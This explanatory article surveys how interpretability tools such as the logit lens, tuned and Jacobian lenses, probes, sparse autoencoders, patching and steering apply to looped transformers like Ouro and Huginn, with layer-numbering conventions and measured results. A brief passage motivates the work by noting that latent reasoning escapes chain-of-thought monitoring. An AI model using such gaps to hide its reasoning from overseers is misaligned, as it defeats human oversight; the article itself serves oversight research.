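# Interpreting transformers that reuse their layers: looped, recurrent-depth and adaptive-computation models

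## What are looped transformers, and which tools are used to read them?

A looped transformer is a transformer that applies the same block of layers more than once to compute a single output. An ordinary transformer passes its input through a stack of different layers, using each layer once. Because a looped model reuses its layers, it can do as much computation as a deeper network while storing fewer layers, which takes less memory. Several research groups have released looped language models since 2025. Some can run the block a different number of times for each token (a word or piece of a word).

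Interpretability researchers study a network's internal states to try to work out what it computes. Most of their tools come from work on ordinary transformers, where "layer 20" refers to both one set of weights and one step in the computation. In a looped transformer, layer 20 runs several times, on a different state each time, so a tool that relies on the layer number may give misleading results.

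Many current models write out their reasoning as text before they answer, so a supervisor can monitor them by reading it. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, point out that such monitoring misses any reasoning a model does not write down. The obvious substitute is white-box oversight, the inspection of a model's internal states, but it depends on tools that still work when the architecture changes.

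### The parts of a transformer, and weight tying

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running state that every layer reads and adds to. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors, a layer computes

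h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The output head comes after the last layer. It normalises the final state and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Weight tying means using the same stored weights in two or more places in a network. This makes the word "layer" ambiguous, so *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses "virtual layer" for one execution of a layer during a forward pass. A physical layer is a layer with its own stored weights. A model that runs 48 physical layers 4 times has 192 virtual layers.

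The idea is older than the current models. In 2016 Alex Graves proposed Adaptive Computation Time, which lets a recurrent neural network learn how many steps to spend on each input. In 2018 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues made the transformer recurrent in depth with the Universal Transformer, which applies one shared block repeatedly and can use Graves's method to decide when to stop processing each token. A year later Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun published deep equilibrium models, which solve directly for a fixed point (a state that the block maps to itself) instead of running a set number of iterations. Researchers working on "deep thinking" networks, which learn algorithms from easy examples and then run for longer on hard ones, added the practice of feeding the original input back in at every step.

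Interest in looping grew again after written chains of thought showed that extra computation at inference time improves a model's reasoning. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports experiments with a four-layer language model looped between 1 and 12 times. Accuracy followed a simple scaling law in the number of loops, and on basic reasoning tasks the estimated effect of looping was 1.19 times that of adding depth with distinct layers. The paper also argues that a looped model can simulate a written chain of thought, with "latent thoughts" in place of sentences. This claim led to much of the later interest in reading the intermediate states.

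### Carry loops and re-read loops

The released looped language models differ in how the prompt reaches the later iterations. Olszowiec and colleagues distinguish carry loops from re-read loops. In a carry loop the embedded prompt x is itself the starting state, and each iteration receives only what the previous one produced:

h(0) = embed(x), h(t+1) = f(h(t)).

If an iteration erases something about the prompt from the state, later iterations have no way to recover it. A re-read loop starts from random noise and receives the encoded prompt e at every iteration:

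e = P(x), s(0) = noise, s(t+1) = f(s(t), e), output = C(s(T)).

The prelude P is a few layers that run once before the loop. The core f is the looped block, and T is the number of iterations. The coda C consists of layers that run once after the loop, followed by the output head. Supplying e again at each iteration is called input injection. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) writes both designs in one notation, in which a carry loop is the special case where the prelude, the injection step and the coda leave their input unchanged.

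Huginn-0125 is the best-known re-read loop, a model that receives the encoded prompt again at every iteration. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained it from scratch with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. It has 2 prelude layers, 4 core layers that repeat, and 2 coda layers. At the start of each iteration, a learned matrix maps the concatenated state and encoded prompt back to the state's width of 5,280 numbers, and the core layers process the result. With 32 iterations, the eight physical layers unfold into 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 virtual layers.

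Geiping and colleagues drew the number of iterations at random for each training sequence. The draws averaged 32, with most below the mean and a few far above it. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight iterations. They chose a random starting state to encourage path independence, meaning that the loop arrives at the same result wherever it starts. The training loss scores only the output after the last iteration, but the number of iterations varies, so the coda is trained to decode states from a wide range of depths.

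Huginn depends heavily on its loop. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the finished model solved none of the problems with one iteration and between 35% and 42% with 32 iterations, depending on how strictly the answer had to match.

Ouro is the main example of a carry loop. Zhu, Wang and colleagues released it in two sizes, 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, after training on 7.7 trillion tokens (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). It has no separate prelude or coda, so the whole stack of 24 or 48 layers runs four times. Training began with eight iterations, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so the developers cut the number to four. They then built the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's 24 layers and training further.

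What sets Ouro apart for interpretability is its loss function. The output head decodes the state at the end of every iteration, and the loss adds up the prediction errors L(t) at all of them:

L = Σ p(t) L(t) − β H(p).

Here p(t) is the probability that an exit gate, a small trained component, assigns to stopping after iteration t. H(p) is the entropy of these probabilities, and subtracting it keeps the gate from putting all its weight on one depth. Training therefore optimises the state at each loop end for decoding, which makes it a supervised loop end. Training does not necessarily do this for the states inside the block, such as the one after layer 10 of the second iteration.

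Parcae is a re-read loop that Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, designed to cure instability in training. They write the update as

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R(h(t), e),

where R contains the transformer layers and A and B are linear maps. If A can stretch the state, repeated application makes it explode, and in their experiments the diverging runs had learned such an A. Parcae restricts A to a diagonal matrix whose entries lie between 0 and 1. It converged at all five learning rates that the developers tried, up to 0.001, while a baseline modelled on Huginn's design but without its extra normalisation converged only at the lowest, 0.0002.

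Other groups convert existing models and avoid the cost of training from scratch. In *LoopUS*, Park, Lee and colleagues divide a pretrained model into an encoder, a looped block and a decoder. The version most relevant here starts from Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba. Layers that trained for a single pass tend to push the state off course when they run repeatedly, so a gate mixes each proposed state with the previous one:

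h(t+1) = α f(h(t)) + (1 − α) h(t),

with α between 0 and 1 and computed separately for every token and every channel of the vector. The encoded prompt enters only as the starting state, which makes LoopUS a carry loop even though it has layers outside the loop. Sean McLeish and colleagues took the other route and retrofitted Llama, TinyLlama and OLMo-2 models with a re-read loop in the style of Huginn.

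The table compares the models. Layer counts and training depths come from Olszowiec and colleagues. The number of virtual layers is the number of looped layers times the training depth, plus the layers outside the loop.

| Model | Core layers (before + after) | Iterations in training | Virtual layers at that depth | How the prompt enters | States that the loss scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 (none) | 4, fixed | 96 | once, as the starting state | every loop end |
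| Ouro-2.6B | 48 (none) | 4, fixed | 192 | once, as the starting state | every loop end |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 25 (2 + 1) | up to 20 | up to 503 | once, as the starting state | a few randomly chosen iterations |
| Huginn-0125 | 4 (2 + 2) | random, mean 32 | 132 | at every iteration | the last iteration drawn |
| Parcae-1.3B | 8 (8 + 8) | random, mean 8 | 80 | at every iteration | the last iteration drawn |
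| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 6 (4 + 4) | random, mean 16 | 104 | at every iteration | the last iteration drawn |

The rows differ in several ways at once. All the re-read models start from noise, train at random depths and have a coda, while none of this is true of Ouro. When a tool works on Ouro and fails on Huginn, the cause could be the injection, the supervision, the coda or the training data. LoopUS helps a little to separate these causes, because it combines a carry loop with a decoder and a variable number of iterations.

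Huang and colleagues separated the effects of some of these choices by training models of 730 million parameters from scratch, each with 28 physical and 112 virtual layers. Placing the loop between a prelude and a coda raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 20.8% to 32.8%. Adding input injection then raised the score on BBH-CoT, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, from 48.3% to 54.9%, but lowered the MATH500 score by 3.6 points. The random start gave no consistent benefit. The complete Huginn-style design beat the Ouro-style one on all ten benchmarks. These experiments measure capability and don't vary which iterations count toward the loss, so they don't show what makes a state readable. But they suggest that developers have reason to prefer preludes, codas and injection, so a method that works only on Ouro's plain loop may not work on later models.

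### How large looped models are

The looped language models that Olszowiec and colleagues list have roughly 1 to 3.5 billion parameters, and research on their internals has used models of similar size. Blayney and colleagues, for instance, studied Ouro-1.4B, Huginn, a retrofitted Llama and a 770-million-parameter Parcae model.

Developers have also built larger looped models. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model with 40 billion parameters whose shared blocks always run twice. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks. Loopie has 20 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active for any one token. Huang and colleagues trained looped mixture-of-experts models with 8 billion parameters, 0.8 billion of them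 active. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) includes experiments on a looped version of Qwen3-4B. At Apple, Wu, Heo and Tan pretrained smaller looped models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, for *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026).

Loopie also runs its layers in an unusual order. Ouro runs layers 1, 2, 3 and then 1, 2, 3 again, while Loopie runs 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. When Gao and colleagues compared the two orders on a model with 6 billion parameters, Loopie's was slightly worse at first but overtook the usual one after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. Loopie's order complicates interpretability because the model never makes a complete pass through a block before repeating layers, so it has no sequence of loop ends to decode.

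An ordinary model can become a looped one after training. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated a run of middle layers in frozen models of up to 30 billion parameters. Simply repeating the layers usually made the models worse. When the researchers instead replaced one large update with several smaller, damped ones, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 2.64 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The gains are small, but an operator could in principle add a loop after an auditor had fitted interpretability tools to the single-pass model.

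Whether looping will spread to much larger models depends partly on how much computation it takes, since weight tying saves memory but not computation. Gao and colleagues argue that Ouro-2.6B with four iterations should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with 32 iterations with one of 112 billion. The figure for Huginn looks too high. Only half of its layers are in the loop, most of its iterations in training need no backward pass, and Geiping and colleagues estimate that training it took about as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer. Even so, looped models should be compared with ordinary models that need similar computation, and Loopie is an attempt to do well in such a comparison. Gao and colleagues report that it beat an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model with matched training time, measured on the same hardware.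 However, by a leading-order count of arithmetic operations, Loopie does about 1.4 times as much work per token as that model.

### Tools for reading and changing internal states

In the formulas below, h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, N is the model's final normalisation and U is its output matrix.

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It sends an intermediate state straight to the output head:

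logits = U N(h(l)).

The result is the prediction that the model would make if the remaining layers did nothing. It is meaningful only if layer l represents its prediction in the coordinates that the output head uses, and training does not enforce this in an ordinary transformer. In a looped model, the end of each iteration is a better place to apply the method because, as Olszowiec and colleagues note, every iteration ends at the same point in the network as the final one. In Ouro, the output head comes directly after that point. In Huginn, the coda comes between them, so researchers also use a coda lens, U N(C(s(t))), where C here stands for the coda layers alone. The coda lens rests on the assumption that the coda can process a state from an early iteration.

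Nora Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for differences in coordinates between layers. It inserts a learned linear map and offset before the output head:

logits = U N(A(l) h(l) + b(l)).

Training adjusts A(l) and b(l) to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Each layer has its own map, so the set of layers must be fixed and known in advance. Because the target is the final prediction, a tuned lens can also learn to predict what later layers will compute. When it does, its output does not prove that the model has already reached that answer at layer l.

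A Jacobian lens takes its map from the model's own derivatives. For a source state and a later target state it averages, over many inputs, how a small change in the source alters the target:

J = E[∂h(target) / ∂h(source)], logits = U N(J h(source)).

The method does not train on outputs. It treats all the computation between the source and target states as a single linear step that is roughly the same for all inputs. In a looped model, this computation may cross one or more loop boundaries, and its length changes with the number of iterations.

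These lenses all end in the vocabulary, so they show only what the output head can express as tokens. A probe can look for any property for which a researcher has labels, such as whether a statement is true. It is a small classifier on a frozen model's states, usually of the form

y = softmax(W h(l) + b),

and the researcher trains W and b on labelled examples. Blayney and colleagues, for example, trained a separate linear probe at every virtual layer to pick out the correct answer to school science questions from the average state over all tokens. A probe assumes that new states encode the property in the same way as the states it was trained on. In ordinary models researchers meet that condition by giving each layer its own probe. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the state, and leaves open whether the model uses it.

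Sparse dictionaries need no labels. A sparse autoencoder, the most common kind, approximates each state as a sum of learned directions d(i), with only a few of the coefficients a(i) above zero at a time:

h(l) ≈ b + Σ a(i) d(i), with a = ReLU(V h(l) + c).

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number or size of active coefficients. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a concept a person can recognise, and they name the directions by looking at the texts that activate them. They normally fit a dictionary to the states of a single layer, so the directions and their names apply to that layer.

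Activation patching tests causes. A researcher runs the model on prompt A and stores a state, then runs it on prompt B and puts the stored state in place of the one that arises there:

effect = m(B with h(l) from A) − m(B).

The measure m is often the logit of a particular answer. A large effect shows that this state carries information that the answer depends on. The procedure assumes that a layer number and a token position identify a single computation, which is true in an ordinary transformer. In a looped transformer, the same layer runs again at the next iteration, and in a re-read loop that iteration also receives the encoded prompt B again.

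Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector v to the state:

h(l) ← h(l) + k v,

where k sets the strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the average states on two sets of prompts, for instance requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal in ordinary chat models. Steering assumes that v means the same thing where the researcher adds it as where the researcher measured it. With a looped model the researcher also has to choose whether to add v at one iteration or every time the layer runs.

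## What replaces the layer number when a block is reused?

Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, so "layer 30" can refer to any of four states. Researchers use three coordinate systems to distinguish such states.

Absolute virtual depth is a layer execution's position in the full sequence of executions. It shows how much computation comes before and after a state. The pair (physical layer, iteration) identifies which weights produced the state and how many times the model had already used them, so researchers can use it to study whether a layer does the same work every time it runs. The distance from the end of the iteration is the number of layers left before the loop starts again. This distance matters most for decoding, because Ouro's output head and Huginn's coda only receive states from the end of an iteration.

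### Converting between the systems

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, count layers and iterations from zero. Their formula for Ouro-2.6B is

v = 48 × step + layer.

The third pass is step 2, so layer 30 on that pass is v = 48 × 2 + 30 = 126. Dividing 126 by 48 gives back the step as the quotient, 2, and the layer as the remainder, 30. The four passes end at v = 47, 95, 143 and 191, so v = 126 is 17 layers before the end of its pass. In the smaller Ouro-1.4B the factor is 24, so v = 47 is the end of the second pass there but the end of the first pass in the larger model.

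In Huginn, the formula for a core layer also has to count the two prelude layers:

v = 2 + 4k + i,

where k is the iteration and i is the layer within the core. With 16 iterations, the prelude takes up v = 0 and 1, the core 2 to 65 and the coda 66 and 67, which makes 68 virtual layers. The eighth iteration has k = 7 and its last layer has i = 3, so it ends at v = 2 + 28 + 3 = 33.

| State | Virtual depth v | (layer, iteration), from zero | Layers left in the iteration |
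|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B, layer 30, first pass | 30 | (30, 0) | 17 |
| Ouro-2.6B, layer 30, third pass | 126 | (30, 2) | 17 |
| Ouro-2.6B, end of the third pass | 143 | (47, 2) | 0 |
| Huginn, third core layer, eighth iteration | 32 | (2, 7) | 1 |
| Huginn, fourth core layer, eighth iteration | 33 | (3, 7) | 0 |
| Huginn, first core layer, ninth iteration | 34 | (0, 8) | 3 |

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, also ran Huginn for 16 iterations, but they number its states differently. Their state 0 is the embedded prompt and their state 1 is the output of the first prelude layer, so each index is one higher than Wang and Reid's. The eighth iteration therefore ends at state 34, and state 33 comes from the third core layer, not the fourth as in Wang and Reid's numbering. This difference matters because, on arithmetic questions, Lu and colleagues found many number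 tokens among the logit lens's top predictions from the third core layer and almost none from the fourth.

Numbering conventions also vary within a single paper. Wang and Reid use r = 8 for a lens whose target is the end of the eighth iteration, but they call that iteration step 7. They also describe v = 66 as the final coda state, although their formula numbers the last coda layer 67. Zhu and colleagues count Ouro's loops from one, so their third loop is step 2 when counting from zero. A label in words, such as "fourth core layer, eighth iteration", avoids the problem.

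### The same measurements in different plots

Blayney and colleagues measured several quantities at every virtual layer and plotted them in two ways. They first grouped the values by physical layer, so each line followed one layer across iterations. They also grouped them by iteration, which gave one line for each pass through the block and let them overlay the passes.

One of these quantities is a mixing score, which measures how widely a layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. It runs from 0, when all the attention falls on a single token, to 1, when the attention is even. In the retrofitted Llama model, each layer's score soon levels off across iterations, at a value specific to that layer. Plotting the same scores in order of virtual depth produces a wave that repeats with every iteration. Someone who saw only this wave might wrongly conclude that the model's behaviour keeps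 changing. Grouping the scores by iteration shows the shape of a single wave, which a researcher can compare with the profile of an ordinary Llama model.

Lu and colleagues found a similar contrast. They tracked the rank of Huginn's final prediction through all the unrolled layers, averaged over 100 arithmetic questions, and the rank jumped up and down with a period of four layers. When they instead followed one core layer at a time, on 67 questions that the model had answered correctly, the rank of the correct answer improved quickly over the first iterations, without the jumps. The period of four came from comparing different layers, which don't all represent a prediction in the same form.

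The physical layer number can hide a repetition, because the 48 layers of Ouro-2.6B began as two copies of the same 24. When Blayney and colleagues plotted the two halves of the block separately, each half went through the same sequence of attention behaviour. A plot by iteration therefore shows two cycles per iteration for Ouro-2.6B and one for the smaller Ouro model.

Distance from the end of an iteration matters when the measuring tool works better at some distances than at others. Wang and Reid encountered this problem with the Jacobian lens, which decodes a state by mapping it to a later target state. They first fitted four lenses to Huginn, with targets at the ends of iterations 4, 8 and 12 and at the end of the coda, and counted how often words related to a prompt appeared among the decoded tokens. The count rose with depth, as if the model were accumulating content, but the later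 states were also closer to their targets, where a Jacobian lens decodes best.

Wang and Reid then fitted twelve more lenses, so that every state lay within one iteration of a target. With these added, the count levelled off across most of the loop. For a prompt about what the largest land animal eats, the original lenses had found none of the words at 32 of the 67 layers, while the full set found some at every layer. Wang and Reid now compare readouts only at matched distances from the target. Lenses fitted at different iterations are also much alike when compared this way.

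### Virtual unrolling

Interpretability software usually identifies a location by its module, the software object that holds a layer's weights. A looped model has fewer modules than states, so the software needs another way to identify each execution. Wang and Reid use virtual unrolling for this.

Take a block of two layers, A and B, that runs twice. The model stores two modules but computes four states:

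h(0) = A(x), h(1) = B(h(0)), h(2) = A(h(1)), h(3) = B(h(2)).

Virtual unrolling works as follows:

1. Each execution becomes a separate node in the computation graph, the record of operations from which software calculates derivatives. The example has four nodes.
2. An adapter replaces the model's list of layers with a longer list of stand-ins, one for each node. Stand-ins 0 and 2 both point to module A, so the adapter does not copy any weights.
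3. A counter tracks how many times each module has run. Stand-in 0 responds only to the first execution of A, and stand-in 2 only to the second.
4. Existing code for fitting a lens can now treat the model as an ordinary stack of four layers. For Ouro-2.6B the stack has 192.

The derivatives between these nodes are exact. By the chain rule,

∂h(3)/∂h(0) = B′(h(2)) · A′(h(1)) · B′(h(0)).

The two factors for B come from the same weights, but they generally differ because B is nonlinear and receives a different state each time. Ouro also normalises the state between passes, and the derivative includes that step.

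Without unrolling, the standard way of recording states keeps only the last state from each reused layer. Researchers usually attach a hook, which is a function that runs whenever a module does, and it stores the module's output under the layer's name. In the example, the hook stores h(0) under "A" and later overwrites it with h(2). In Ouro-2.6B, a recording labelled "layer 30" would contain only the state at v = 174, from the last pass, and the states at v = 30, 78 and 126 would be lost. In Huginn with 16 iterations, the recording would keep 4 of the 64 core states.

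This error is hard to notice because the software gives no warning. The recorded state has the expected shape, and a probe or sparse dictionary will train on it normally. The researcher may then report a finding about "layer 30" that holds only for the last iteration. Hooks that edit states have the opposite problem, because they apply the edit on every pass unless the researcher restricts them to one.

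Wang and Reid describe three more errors that spoil a fitted lens without any warning:

- Huginn's code can run some iterations without tracking derivatives, which saves memory in training. If a researcher passes the number of iterations as a single value, the code leaves all of them untracked, and every derivative through the loop comes out as exactly zero. The remedy is to request zero untracked iterations and r tracked ones.
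- Huginn draws a new random starting state for each forward pass. Averaging derivatives over such passes mixes different computations, so the adapter sets the random seed before every call and switches off any further noise.
- Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding intermediate states and recomputing them when the software calculates derivatives. The recomputation runs the layers again, which advances the counters and assigns states to the wrong virtual layers. Researchers have to leave it off.

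Wang and Reid also wrote tests for their adapter. They check that the derivative is nonzero at every iteration, that each physical layer gives a different state each time it runs, that the last virtual layer reproduces the model's own logits exactly, and that two runs with the same seed agree bit for bit. The test for different states would expose the overwriting hook.

### Depth chosen at test time

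Virtual unrolling needs a fixed number of iterations, but a looped model may not have one. In Huginn, the user can choose a new number for each forward pass. With 16 iterations, v = 66 is the first coda layer. With 32 iterations, v = 66 is the first core layer of the seventeenth iteration, and the coda starts at 130. An absolute index in Huginn therefore means little without the total number of iterations. Wang and Reid used 16 iterations, half of the training average, and so did Lu and colleagues. Their indices therefore refer to the same unrolled model after correcting for the shift by one.

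The pair (physical layer, iteration) is more robust. Huginn's core receives no information about the current or total number of iterations, so if the starting state is the same, the state after the eighth iteration is the same in a run of 8 iterations as in a run of 32. In the 8-iteration run, the coda turns that state into the output, while in the 32-iteration run the state goes back into the core. Geiping and colleagues also tried a core that takes the current step as an input, but those models could not extrapolate to other depths.

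Ouro can also stop early once the cumulative probability from its exit gate reaches a threshold q that the user sets. A lower q can move the last virtual layer of Ouro-2.6B from 191 to 143, 95 or 47, and different tokens can stop at different layers.

### Random starting states

Ordinary transformers and Ouro compute the same internal states every time they run on the same prompt, apart from small numerical differences. Huginn starts from noise, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different states at the same layer and iteration.

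Geiping and colleagues started Huginn from several random states and found that its state followed similar trajectories, with the same fixed points, orbits and drifts. This suggests that the starting state matters little in later iterations, but the first few have had less time to move away from the noise. Fixing the seed makes an experiment repeatable, but to show how much the result depends on the seed, a researcher has to repeat the measurement with several seeds and report the spread. In activation patching, the runs with and without the patch should also share a starting state, since otherwise part of the measured effect may come from the difference in noise.

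Geiping and colleagues also tested a version in which each new token starts from the final state of the previous token. This saved one to two iterations on average. Starting this way also changes what "iteration 1" means, because the state already contains the result of earlier computation.

### Attention keys and values at each iteration

In attention, each token supplies a key, which later tokens use to decide how much to attend to it, and a value, which is the information they take from it. Models that generate text cache these vectors to avoid recomputing them for every new token. An ordinary transformer stores one set per layer for each token. A looped layer uses the same matrices at each iteration but computes its keys and values from a different state, so a full cache needs one set per virtual layer. Huginn's core has 4 layers, so running it for 32 iterations requires 4 × 32 = 128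 sets per token.

Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn works with far fewer cache sets. They gave the cache a budget of k iterations and had iteration i read and write entry i mod k. A budget of four reduces the 128 sets to 16. The model scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, against 5.63 with the standard setup, so sharing did no visible harm on that test.

Sharing cache entries across iterations changes which states interact. With a budget of four, iterations 1, 5, 9, ..., 29 all write to the same entry. When the model begins the next token, that entry holds the keys and values from iteration 29, so the new token at iteration 1 attends to earlier tokens' states from iteration 29. When the model processes a complete text in one pass, all tokens go through the iterations together, and iteration 1 attends to iteration 1. The same text can therefore produce different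 states at the same layer and iteration, depending on whether the model processed it in one pass or generated it token by token.

Early stopping has a similar effect. If an earlier token stopped after 10 iterations, a later token at iteration 20 has no matching cache entry to attend to. Geiping and colleagues let the later token use the earlier token's deepest available entry, which works because the same matrices produced all the entries. Wang and Reid avoided these complications by running every forward pass without a cache, so their measurements apply to tokens that go through the iterations together.

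## Does the logit lens work on intermediate iterations?

Every iteration of a looped model ends at the same point in the network, so the resulting state should resemble those the output path normally receives. Olszowiec and colleagues therefore argue that decoding such a state "needs no approximation".

The argument is sound for Ouro, because training applied the output head at the end of all four loops. It is weaker for other models. The same weights produce the states after iterations 1 and 16, but those states can differ so much that the output path handles one well and the other badly. In models with a coda, the argument also supports the coda lens rather than the logit lens, because the coda normally follows the loop. The argument applies only to the ends of iterations, which are 4 of the 192 virtual layers in Ouro-2.6B.

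Olszowiec and colleagues decoded every iteration through each model's full output path and measured how often the decoded prediction matched the next token in the text of competition math problems. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% at the first iteration to 62.0%. LoopUS started at 24.0%, reached 42.1% one iteration later and then hardly changed. The low starting values could mean that the model hasn't computed its prediction yet, or that the state already contains the prediction in a form the output path can't decode. Decoding the same state in two ways helps distinguish these cases.

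### Two lenses on the same Huginn states

Lu and colleagues made this comparison on 100 questions from an arithmetic test that OpenAI built for GPT-3. Each question combines three one-digit numbers, as in (9 + 8) * 2. The researchers used a system message and four worked examples to instruct Huginn to give only the final answer. They decoded the state at the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the start of its answer. They used the logit lens and a coda lens that also normalises the state before the coda, as Huginn's own code does. Huginn gets only 19% of these questions right, so they tracked the rank of the token that the model finally predicted, whether or not it was correct.

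In ordinary transformers, the logit lens often shows a rough guess in early layers that later layers gradually refine. In Huginn, the rank of the final prediction instead jumped in a four-layer pattern. Under the logit lens, the final prediction ranked far down the list at the fourth core layer and much higher at most other layers. The coda lens showed the opposite, with a high rank at the fourth core layer and low ranks elsewhere.

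The decoded tokens make the difference easy to see. The table lists the top five for one question at the last of 16 iterations.

| Core layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Second | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| Third | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

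The pattern holds across the 100 questions. Lu and colleagues counted how many of the top five tokens could begin a whole number. With the coda lens, nearly 100% could at the fourth core layer and almost none could at the first two. With the logit lens, many could at the first three layers and almost none could at the fourth.

During training the coda received states only from the fourth core layer, so there is no reason to expect it to work on the others. At the last iteration, the model produces its output by decoding the fourth layer with the coda, so the coda lens results there are unsurprising. The earlier iterations are more informative. For the question in the table, the coda lens already gave 5, 1, 6, 2 and 7 at the eighth iteration. At the first iteration it gave a minus sign, "Question", "Your", "Answer" and "The" for all three questions that the paper lists. In these examples,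 the coda lens output reflects the particular question by halfway through the run, but not after one iteration.

It is harder to explain why the logit lens works on the first three core layers, whose states never go directly to the coda or the output head. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is different because its output goes both to the next iteration and to the coda. This may explain the difference, but not why the first three layers are readable.

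Copying may be part of the reason. The loading code that Wang and Reid describe shows that Huginn uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them. If attention copies digits from the question into the final position, the logit lens could therefore decode them as digits before the model has calculated anything. Counting number tokens can't rule this out, because copied digits would count too. The rank of the model's own prediction is a stricter measure, and it was also good at most of these layers, so copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

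Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check a lens separately for each layer. When they then looked for intermediate results of the calculations, they based their main analysis on the logit lens at the third core layer and the coda lens at the fourth, and put the graphs for the other layers in an appendix. In a five-week project, von Busch (2026) applied the logit lens and a version of it adapted to Huginn, and reports that the decoded answers sometimes changed from wrong to right over the iterations. The published summary gives no measurements, so it is weak evidence.

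### Ouro's loop ends

Ouro has no coda, so the logit lens at a loop end is the same operation that training optimised. Wang and Reid compared the distribution q decoded at each loop end of Ouro-2.6B with the model's final distribution p, on text from Wikipedia. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i) / q(i)),

where the sum runs over all tokens i in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and identical distributions score zero. The first three loop ends were 1.7, 0.5 and 0.1 nats from the final distribution. Taking p as the reference, 1.7 nats means that q gives tokens drawn from p about 5.5 times less probability, in the geometric mean, than p does. At 0.1 nats the factor is only 1.1. The top token matched the final one in 60% of cases at the first loop end and in 92% at the third.

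These distances measure how much the model's prediction changes in later loops, not decoding error. If Ouro stopped after the first loop, the decoded distribution would be its actual output, so the 1.7 nats measure the change over the remaining three loops.

Decoding gets worse when the state comes from inside a loop rather than from its end. One layer before the end of the fourth loop, the divergence from the final distribution is 0.8 nats and the top token matches in 71% of cases. The state at the end of the third loop decodes to a distribution much closer to the final one, even though it is 48 layers before the output. How well a state decodes in Ouro depends more on whether training applied the output head to that kind of state than on its distance from the output. In an ordinary transformer, one would instead expect the state nearest the output to decode best.

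Wang and Reid also used the logit lens to compare Ouro and Huginn with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 distinct layers. They applied it at every layer and token position to eight chat prompts and the models' replies. Huginn has 68 virtual layers at 16 iterations, so its depth is nearly the same as Qwen's.

| State | Top decoded token is the actual next token | Mean probability of the actual next token |
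|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B, inside a loop | 1–7% | not given |
| Ouro-2.6B, loop ends | 64–71% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Huginn, core, from the fourth iteration on | 15–25% | 0.02–0.045 |
| Huginn, coda | 63% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, layers 8–40 | at most 9% | 0.003 at layer 36 |

The probabilities are lower bounds because Wang and Reid stored only the top eight tokens at each position and counted the probability of any other token as zero. For comparison, a random guess would give about 0.00001.

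Huginn's core is thus readable at every depth, but only weakly. If the top token is right in about 20% of cases and the mean probability is about 0.03, then a correct top token can have a probability of at most 0.15 on average. For example, one prompt asked for a description of a big match without naming the sport. While Huginn was writing about a stadium "pulsating with" something, the logit lens at a late iteration had "excitement" as the top token, with a probability of only 0.06. A researcher who looks only at the top token will overestimate how clear these readouts are.

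Blayney and colleagues found a related pattern in the smaller Ouro-1.4B, using multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Easy test. They ran the model on each question with each possible answer appended. At every virtual layer, they decoded the states with the logit lens, summed the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and chose the answer with the highest total. In Ouro's later loops, the accuracy of this choice starts high, falls in the early layers of the loop and recovers towards the end.

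Their explanation is that each loop ends with a state close to the output vocabulary, and the early layers of the next loop convert it back into a form better suited to further computation. They attribute this to the absence of a coda, which means that the looped block has to prepare the output itself. Someone who knew only the logit-lens curve might conclude that Ouro forgets the answer at the start of each loop and then finds it again. A change in how the state represents the answer would produce the same curve. (Whether content survives the crossing in its original form is a separate question, which Wang and Reid tested with the Jacobian lens.)

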